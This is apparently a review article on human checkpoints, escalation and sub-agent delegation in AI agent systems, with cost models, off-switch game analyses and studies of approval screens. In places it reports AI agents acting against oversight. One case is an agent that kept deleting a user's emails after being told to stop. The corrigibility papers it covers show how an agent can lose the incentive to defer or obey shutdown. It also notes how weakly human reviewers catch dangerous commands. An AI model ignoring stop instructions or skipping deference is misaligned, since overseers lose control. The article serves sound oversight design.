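# Human checkpoints, escalation and delegation to sub-agents in AI agent systems

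## What checkpoints, escalation and delegation change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. A tool here is any software the system can call to get information or change something, such as a web browser, command shell, database or email account. A system that reads a complaint, looks up the order and pays the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy is not. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with ordinary software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results.

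Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that an agent does tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and its use of tools. A definition based on tools is practical because an outsider can check it by looking at which tools the system can call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses a definition of that kind.

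Agents make mistakes that somebody has to catch, but having a person approve every action becomes unworkable as tasks get longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. A designer can bring a person into the workflow by having the agent pause at a fixed step (a checkpoint) or stop and ask when a case looks doubtful (escalation). A designer can also take a person out of the workflow by having the agent pass work that a person used to do to another agent (multi-agent delegation, or delegation for short).

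### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without human involvement. Agency is what the agent can perceive and change. Writers often confuse the two, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for keeping them separate because a designer can adjust each one independently. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency, but its autonomy is high if it runs in the background and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

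*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on public bodies and other regulated settings, gives more realistic office examples of the same contrast. One agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without anyone directing it, but it cannot alter any official record. Another can update a database or send a formal notification, but only when a human operator triggers that step. Safin and Balta count both tools and access to information as part of agency, and they measure agency against the task, so a second search engine adds no agency if the agent could already find everything it needed.

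Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can keep a very capable model at low autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, or let a modest one run alone on a narrow job. In some software, a single line of code sets the level of autonomy. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, gives each agent a setting for human input with three values. On "always" the agent seeks input after every step, on "terminate" it continues until it receives a command to end, and on "never" it runs without human input. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected the code of ten applications that use AutoGen and put seven in the band where agents never consult the user. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, reach a similar view from a review of the software that surrounds language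 models. They describe autonomy as a setting of that software, which an operator can choose for each task or even each tool.

### Five levels of each

Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The warning still applies, since someone who used to do a job and now approves a machine's version of it is doing different work.

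Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The user and agent divide up a plan and work in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. At L3 the user is a consultant and the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further and accepts comments, but the user may have no means of taking over. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off. When deciding the format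 of the final report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks for a yes or no. At L5 the user is an observer. The agent does everything, and the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Safin and Balta borrow these levels but change the observer's role, so that the observer monitors the agent and can intervene. This makes a large difference for catching errors, because a supervisor who can only shut down the whole system is very unlikely to do so over one misfiled letter, while one who can pull back that letter can correct the mistake.

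For agency they add a scale of their own, in which each level normally includes the abilities of the levels below it.

| Agency level | What the agent can reach | Example from Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|
| L1, model only | The material someone gives it; no tools | Reasoning, drafting and summarising from supplied text |
| L2, internal | Safe local tools with no outside access | Flagging missing fields in a draft form |
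| L3, read-only | Outside sources, without changing them | Searching case law and returning a memo with citations |
| L4, reversible writes | Outside changes that are cheap to undo | Creating a pending case note that a caseworker can amend |
| L5, committed writes | Outside changes that are costly to undo | Submitting a filing that only a formal cancellation or appeal can reverse |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the action and the system it affects, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

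Products rarely operate at a single autonomy level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5, while business agents that customers configure themselves often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent alone spanned L2 to L4. It therefore makes more sense to ask what level a particular step has than what level an agent has.

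Even at a single step, practice can differ from design. Effective autonomy is the share of a workflow that actually runs without a human decision, whatever the written policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users still did some monitoring, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But someone who read only the default settings would misjudge who was deciding what. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar gap in AutoGen, where one agent can converse with a person while running numerous sub-agents that take no human input. A reviewer checking for a human in the loop would find one and could overlook the sub-agents running without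 one.

### How each lever works

Safin and Balta define a checkpoint by its trigger. The workflow stops every time it reaches a step that the designer chose in advance, however confident the agent is. A person can then approve, reject or correct the work before the workflow continues. Because the checkpoint's position is fixed, an auditor can tell from the design alone where someone had the chance to review the work. Adding a checkpoint lowers autonomy at that step towards L4, and removing it raises autonomy towards L5. The diagnostic question is whether the step should be reviewed every time, regardless of how good the output is.

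With escalation, the agent runs alone in ordinary cases and hands over when its confidence drops below a threshold, when the inputs are ambiguous or contradictory, or when the case lies outside its remit. This too lowers autonomy, but only for the cases that trigger it. Safin and Balta have the designer ask whether reliability varies from input to input and whether the system can detect low-confidence cases while it is running. Detection is the weak point, because an agent that is wrong but confident does not escalate, so no person learns that the case needed attention. Safin and Balta describe the agent itself as deciding when to stop, but a separate detector can do this, and their own worked example uses a classifier's confidence score.

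Delegation raises autonomy. The orchestrator, the agent in charge of the whole task, gives a sub-task to a sub-agent with its own instructions, context and tools, then uses the result without anyone signing it off. The question to ask before delegating is whether a specialised agent can handle the sub-task reliably without human sign-off. It is easy to answer too quickly, because people who do a sub-task often check things in passing. A clerk summarising a letter, for example, may notice that it belongs to another department. If no procedure ever listed that check, it will be missing from the list of things the sub-agent has to replace.

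Feng and colleagues' definitions allow an agent's "user" to be another AI agent, so a sub-agent that constantly consults its orchestrator would count as low in autonomy even though no person ever hears from it. Safin and Balta count only human involvement. Their measure is more useful for determining who catches errors, but it leaves out any checking that agents do on each other.

Checkpoints, escalation and delegation also interact with agency, meaning what an agent is able to do. Safin and Balta argue that the less a person is around to correct errors, the less agency an agent should have, unless the model can handle the work reliably alone. They draw curves along which different mixes of autonomy and agency are equally workable, but they say explicitly that the curves are qualitative, and nobody has measured where they run. The argument is sensible, but a designer cannot use it to work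 out how much agency to remove along with a checkpoint.

### A document classifier, with and without the checkpoint

Safin and Balta's main example comes from a public-sector organisation that continuously receives PDFs, receipts and emails with attachments. For each item, the system must identify the responsible unit, write a summary and send the item by email. Domain experts classified items by reading the title and skimming the body.

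Two sub-agents now do parts of this. One writes a structured summary of every item. The other combines the summary with the output of existing machine-learning classifiers, which propose a unit, and writes a justification in plain language. Safin and Balta treat both as delegation, but the term fits the summary better. The summary replaces the expert's skim, whereas they mention no one who used to write justifications. The justification puts an explanation on record for every item, whether or not anyone reviews the item before it goes out.

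The main design decision was whether a domain expert should check every item before dispatch. At this checkpoint, the expert reviews the proposed unit, the summary and the justification in a web interface and confirms before the email is sent. As the classifiers grew more accurate, the designers expected too few misdirected items to justify reviewing every one, so they left the checkpoint out of the production system. They replaced it with an escalation rule that sends an item to an expert if the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold and dispatches all other items without review. In Safin and Balta's terms, the system runs at autonomy L5 when confidence is high and drops to L4 when it is low.

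Suppose a letter about a building permit is about to be sent to the tax office by mistake. In the manual process, the expert who reads the letter is responsible for routing it correctly, and the tax office can catch the mistake if the expert doesn't. With the sub-agents and the checkpoint, an expert still reviews the routing before the letter is sent, but may be judging from a summary. A summary that leaves out the permit can make the proposed unit, the justification and the expert's impression all wrong. With escalation, the letter goes to the expert only if its score is low. If the score is high, the letter goes straight to the tax office, where whoever opens the email is the first person who can notice the mistake.

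Safin and Balta rely on that person. They considered write staging, which would hold each dispatch as a draft until someone commits it, but decided against it because the recipients provided a natural layer of error correction. They therefore rate the email step as agency L4, a reversible action. When Anthropic sorted the actions of its customers' agents, it gave sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible one. The two ratings are compatible, since a colleague can forward a misdirected email but an email read by a member of the public can't be taken back. Still, the classifier's emails are reversible only if the recipients notice the mistake and act on it.

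Safin and Balta report no error rates for the system with or without the checkpoint, and they leave empirical validation to future work, so the classifier illustrates the design but does not test it. A hypothetical example shows what a test would have to measure. In this example, the classifier assigns 20 of 1,000 items to the wrong unit, and an expert stops 80% of the wrong items they review (the expert's catch rate). With the checkpoint, the expert reviews all 1,000 items and stops 16 of the 20 errors, so 4 go out. If an escalation rule instead sends the expert only 100 items, including half of the errors, the expert stops 8 of those 10. The other 2 go out, along with the 10 that scored too high to be escalated. The receiving units then get 12 misrouted items instead of 4, and the expert reads 900 fewer documents.

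The result depends mostly on how many wrong items score above the threshold, and better overall accuracy does not necessarily reduce that number. If the classifier improves until it makes only 10 errors, but all 10 score above the threshold, the expert will see none of them and 10 misrouted items will still go out.

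## Working out when a pause is worth its cost

A review costs time whether or not it finds anything, so it has to save enough on the occasions when it does. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, c the reviewer's catch rate and k the cost of one review, including any time the agent spends waiting. Without a review the expected loss is p·L. The reviewer removes a share c of that, which saves p·c·L on average. A checkpoint pays when this saving exceeds k plus the cost of good work wrongly stopped. If the reviewer stops a share f of good actions and each such stop costs G, the condition is:

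p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·G

All the costs have to be in one unit, such as money or minutes of staff time. L is usually the hardest to estimate, and making an action easier to undo lowers it.

Suppose an expert reviews every item from the hypothetical classifier that sends 20 of 1,000 items to the wrong unit. The expert spends two minutes on each item, stops 80% of the errors and never stops a correct item. Each review then prevents 0.016 misrouted items on average, so reviewing everything saves time only if a misrouted item creates more than 125 minutes of work.

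That average covers very different items. The 100 items with low confidence scores contain half of the errors, and reviewing those saves time if a misrouted item wastes more than 25 minutes. For the other 900, the threshold is 225 minutes. If a misrouted item wastes three hours, the total time spent on reviews and errors is 3,600 minutes with no review, 2,720 with every item reviewed, and 2,360 with only the 100 low-confidence items reviewed. A designer who compares reviewing everything only with reviewing nothing would keep the full checkpoint and miss the faster option.

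### The escalation threshold

An escalation rule makes the same comparison case by case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an agent that makes a yes-or-no prediction, estimates its chance of being right, then acts on the prediction or hands the case to a person. The loss is zero if the agent acts on a right prediction, L if it acts on a wrong one, and k if it hands the case over. In the model, the person always gets the answer right.

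If the agent's confidence is s, acting has an expected cost of (1 − s)·L. Escalating costs less when k is below this amount, that is, when s < 1 − k/L. This is the best threshold because the two options cost the same at s = 1 − k/L, so a lower threshold would make the agent act too often and a higher one would make it escalate too often. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review (L = 4k), the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 75%.

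This only works if the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that cases given 75% confidence turn out right 75% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the confidence estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the agent overstates its confidence by ten percentage points, it will act on a case it has a 65% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of 1.4k, when asking would have cost k. If it understates its confidence by ten points, it will ask about a case it had an 80% chance of getting right, at a cost of k, to avoid an expected loss of 0.8k. Real biases are less uniform, and the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested erred in different directions on different tasks.

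The paper acknowledges that it assumes known, fixed costs, which real costs often aren't. Its assumption of a perfect reviewer matters more. The following extension to an imperfect reviewer is not in the paper, though it uses the same comparison. If the person stops only a share c of wrong actions, escalating costs k plus the expected loss from the errors the person misses, (1 − s)·(1 − c)·L. Escalation then has the lower expected cost only when s is below 1 − k/(c·L).

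The table shows the resulting thresholds. The 13.6% in its last row is the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Reviewer's catch rate | L = 4k | L = 10k | L = 50k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ask below 75% | Ask below 90% | Ask below 98% |
| 50% | Ask below 50% | Ask below 80% | Ask below 96% |
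| 25% | Never ask | Ask below 60% | Ask below 92% |
| 13.6% | Never ask | Ask below 26% | Ask below 85% |

An agent should ask fewer questions when its reviewer is worse, because a question to someone who rarely notices errors is mostly a delay. At L = 4k and a catch rate of 25%, the saving only just covers the review even when the action is certain to be wrong. A result of "never ask" may mean that the organisation needs a better reviewer or shouldn't automate the action, so it isn't by itself a reason for the agent to go ahead.

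Stopping good work by mistake lowers the threshold further, to (c·L − k)/(c·L + f·G), where f is the share of good actions the reviewer stops and G is the loss from each of those stops. With L = 4k and a 90% catch rate, the threshold is 72% if the reviewer never stops good work, and 65% if the reviewer stops 20% of good actions at a loss of 2k each.

The formula also assumes that the catch rate, c, is the same for every case. If the cases that confuse the agent also confuse people, the catch rate will be lowest on the cases the agent escalates. The catch rate can also fall as the number of questions grows, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A higher threshold would then send more cases to the reviewer and make each review less useful.

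*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a different threshold for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible model. If the stronger model is right with probability q and the handover costs k, the agent should hand over at the end of its work when its confidence is below q − k/L. With L = 4k and q = 0.5, the threshold is 25%, compared with 50% under the formula for a reviewer with a 50% catch rate. The thresholds differ because Shaikh's stronger model does the task again and can replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas the reviewer only looks for errors in what the agent proposes. A designer therefore has to know whether the person will check the agent's answer or start afresh. Shaikh reaches the same conclusion about calibration, and argues that improving it matters more than refining the rule for handing over.

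### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of error regardless of errors at other steps, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5%, which leaves a 39.5% chance of at least one error.

If someone reviews every step, an error survives only when the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. The chance of at least one surviving error in N steps is 1 − (1 − p·(1 − c))^N, where p is the chance of an error at each step and c is the reviewer's catch rate. Over 50 steps, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lowers this chance from 39.5% to 4.9%, while one who catches 13.6% lowers it only to 35.2%. If neither reviewer ever stops good work, the 50 reviews are worth having when a spoiled task costs more than about 144 times as much as one review with the first reviewer, and more than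 about 1,160 times as much with the second.

A single review of the finished work would replace 50 reviews and, if it caught 90% of the spoiled runs, would leave a 3.9% chance of an undetected error. But it comes too late to stop a payment or an email that went out at step 12, and the error may no longer be visible by then. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

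In the same data, whether a step was wrong depended strongly on whether the previous step was wrong. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

Because this clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs, a calculation that treats errors as independent overstates how many runs go wrong and understates how badly the affected runs go. Suppose the chance of an error at each step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, at the software-engineering rates. In the long run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, 91% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. With the clustering, and a first step that is wrong 3.0% of the time, 78% would.

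Clustering also makes catching an error early more valuable than p·c·L, since stopping one error may prevent several more. Errors tend to come early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the typical fault occurred 18% of the way through.

Some of the clustering may occur simply because hard tasks produce more errors than easy ones. But there is experimental evidence that errors also cause further errors. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave language models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier work, and the models' later accuracy fell. The same paper's manual analysis of agent failures on three benchmarks estimated that between 20% and 48% followed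 a similar pattern, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing software test exposes an error the agent overlooked, while computer-use tasks seldom provide such clear feedback.

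Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovering from errors matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest judging a reviewer by how soon errors get corrected as well as by how many get caught.

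The 39.5% is therefore a starting point for a designer rather than a forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not an established law, and concludes that real runs tend to either go fine or derail badly.

Reviewers' misses may also be correlated. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. If both read the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Wang and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty with automated checkers, which often have the same information as the agent they are checking.

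### The off-switch game

In the cost model, a designer imposes the pause. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have reason to pause by itself. In their game, a robot can act at once, propose the action to a human and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what the action is worth to her. She knows, although she could not have written down all her preferences in advance.

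A rational human allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. By waiting for her decision, the robot keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the general result that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

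Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −40 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 7 − 12 = −5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action to a perfect reviewer is worth 7 on average, because she allows it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. A robot that already knew the action's value would gain nothing by asking her. An uncertain robot would gain nothing by asking a reviewer who approved everything, because its average would still be −5.

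Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that people make mistakes, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In general, the robot has less reason to wait when the person is less reliable or when it is surer of what the person wants. Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but they don't recommend making it as unsure as possible, because an agent with too little confidence in its actions is ineffective.

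They model human error as noise that matters most when little is at stake. In one version of their formula, a person who errs often enough to approve only 73% of actions worth +10 would still stop 98% of those worth −40. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, let through most of the commands that should have worried them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more flexible formula, which allows for a person who is accurate about good actions but poor at spotting bad ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of good actions and stops 13.6% of bad ones. The 97% is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, used here as a stand-in for the rate on good actions. The approved good actions contribute 0.7 × 0.97 × 10 = 6.8, and the bad actions that get through subtract 0.3 × 0.864 × 40 = 10.4. Asking this reviewer is therefore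 worth about −3.6, which is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing. Asking would be worthwhile only if she stopped more than about 43% of the bad actions.

The example shows a gap in the cost model. Review improves the result from −5 to −3.6, so the checkpoint passes the test as long as it costs less than 1.4. But the test compares the checkpoint only with letting the agent act unreviewed, so a weak checkpoint can pass even when the organisation would be better off not acting at all.

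### Later objections to the game

A little human error can remove an assistant's reason to wait for an answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

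Neth's example depends on an assistant that is already 90% sure. That dependence is worrying because the original argument was supposed to work without anyone having to get the robot's prior beliefs right. Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. An assistant that could hear the user's answer and still decide for itself would lose nothing by listening, but it might then ignore her.

Sometimes ignoring a person is the better choice. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the work of Milli and colleagues, an agent with a good model of an error-prone person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. The trouble is that an agent with a bad model would reason in the same way. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that mistakes in how programmers specify the agent's possible goals can remove its incentive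 to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, in which an agent learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with them.)

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the assumption that the game lasts one round. Suppose the robot proposes a bad action in the first of 100 rounds and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns from this that the action was bad, but another might be good, so it does better to stay on and propose that one next. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this because she can reject an action without ending the game.

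Asking a person has a cost, k. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless, so a robot should sometimes act without asking. Breaking a plan into small pieces makes each piece easier for a person to judge, but it also means more questions.

Even with a perfectly rational person and free questions, the robot may be right not to ask if it knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

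| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new-system code, which could crash her computer. It runs the old-system code without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly.

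Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. This problem disappears if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, because the user can then safely make every decision. A reviewer who sees only a short summary has far less information than that.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to today's agents. The robot in the game maximises expected utility, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care about human preferences. It argues that such an agent would care whether it disobeyed an order, even if disobedience led to the same later events. This uncertainty affects escalation more than checkpoints. Ordinary software can enforce a checkpoint whatever the agent would gain by skipping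 it, provided that the agent can't change that software. An escalation rule that relies on the agent to report its own doubts has no such enforcement.

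## Placing fixed checkpoints and measuring what reviewers catch

A checkpoint only works if the agent can't act before the person answers. A safety researcher at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on her email. The agent began deleting messages anyway and continued after she told it to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case to show that a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. The model reads the instruction along with the rest of its input and may fail to follow it.

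A designer can enforce a pause by putting ordinary software between the agent and its tools. If the agent asks to delete 40 messages, for example, the software holds the request until a person approves it. The approval should cover only the exact request the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking again if the file or the recipient changes after the review.

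Enforcement still depends on recognising which requests need a pause. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by what they can do, such as spend, send or delete, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation that banned one type of action at a time, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Users can also switch the pause off, as experienced Claude Code users often do.

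### Which steps get a checkpoint

Published advice mostly ranks steps by the harm they could do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists money transfers, deletions, the handling of passwords and other credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders. It recommends that designers assign each an explicit form of oversight, and says that high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. This is design advice, not a measured result, but it fits the cost model, in which a larger loss justifies a more expensive review.

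Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with an automated classifier, sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control lets a person inspect those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

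When the steps of a long task are all fairly harmless but often go wrong, potential harm isn't enough to decide where users should check. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. When users find a wrong result, they go back to the last step they confirmed, look through the later steps for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Checking more often means spending more time confirming steps but less time finding errors and redoing work. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoints that minimize expected total time.

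To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% to it when the error came late. A check near the start is therefore most useful on tasks where the agent is likely to go wrong early.

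The schedule assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will notice the error. That was reasonable in the experiment, where six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, but less safe in the pilot study with real agents, where participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time, so it would treat a wrong payment like any other step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

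### Approving a plan or single actions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but approve 97% of its requests for single actions. Neither figure measures the share of bad plans or actions that users catch, because approving 97% of requests would be right if 97% were safe, and a user may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people consider a plan more carefully than a single command that follows dozens of others.

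People don't always read plans closely either. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans. Six of the ten software practitioners interviewed for the paper described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing straight through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. One later lost 30 minutes to a problem that a skipped section of the plan would have revealed.

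Felder and colleagues then built a tool that displays the agent's assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests separately, so a developer can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature with this tool and another with the standard plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with the new tool and 8.2 with the standard mode. The developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with the new tool, compared with 6 times in the standard mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7.

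Coding agents then carried out all 32 plans without help. They followed 31 of the 33 developer requests that could be traced from the new tool's plans into the code, compared with 11 of 18 from the standard plans. The samples are small, and the new workflow also gave the agents different instructions for carrying out a plan, so the display alone may not explain the difference. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a plan from the new tool, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

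Even careful approval of an agent's plan doesn't cover the actions that later replace or fill in its steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared stated plans with action logs in 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. A typical plan had about six steps, while a typical session had 59 actions. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when it had departed from the plan, so departures aren't a sign of bad work.

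Approving single actions has the opposite weakness, since each action may look fine while the whole sequence does something the user ruled out. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the restriction.

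Some products ask for approval at both levels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent that seeks approval for its plan and again for the finished code change. The plan review can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, and the later review can catch a departure from the plan if the reviewer compares the code with the plan.

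### What the screen shows

Hossain and colleagues used cases like the invoice one to test four approval screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
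| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last screen added no information, but it stated the consequence in one sentence, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and linked that sentence to the steps behind it. Reviewers who used it approved fewer bad requests than those who read the log, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens,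 approving 7 of 30 bad requests on each.

If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment, moving from the short description to the last screen would stop about three more bad requests. It would also take nearly five more hours of reviewing and block about 58 more good requests. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries, which is a reason to keep the detailed screen for a few important steps.

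Poor approval screens also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved approval requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains. In another 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

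But more detail isn't always better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of agent actions, and a redesigned display raised their confidence most when they were wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that live human supervision helped web agents avoid manipulative page designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, but narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

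The checkpoint screen in Safin and Balta's document classifier could also show the passage of the letter that supports the proposed unit, so that the expert can check the routing against the source.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic has published the largest direct comparison of human and automated approval. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

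The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

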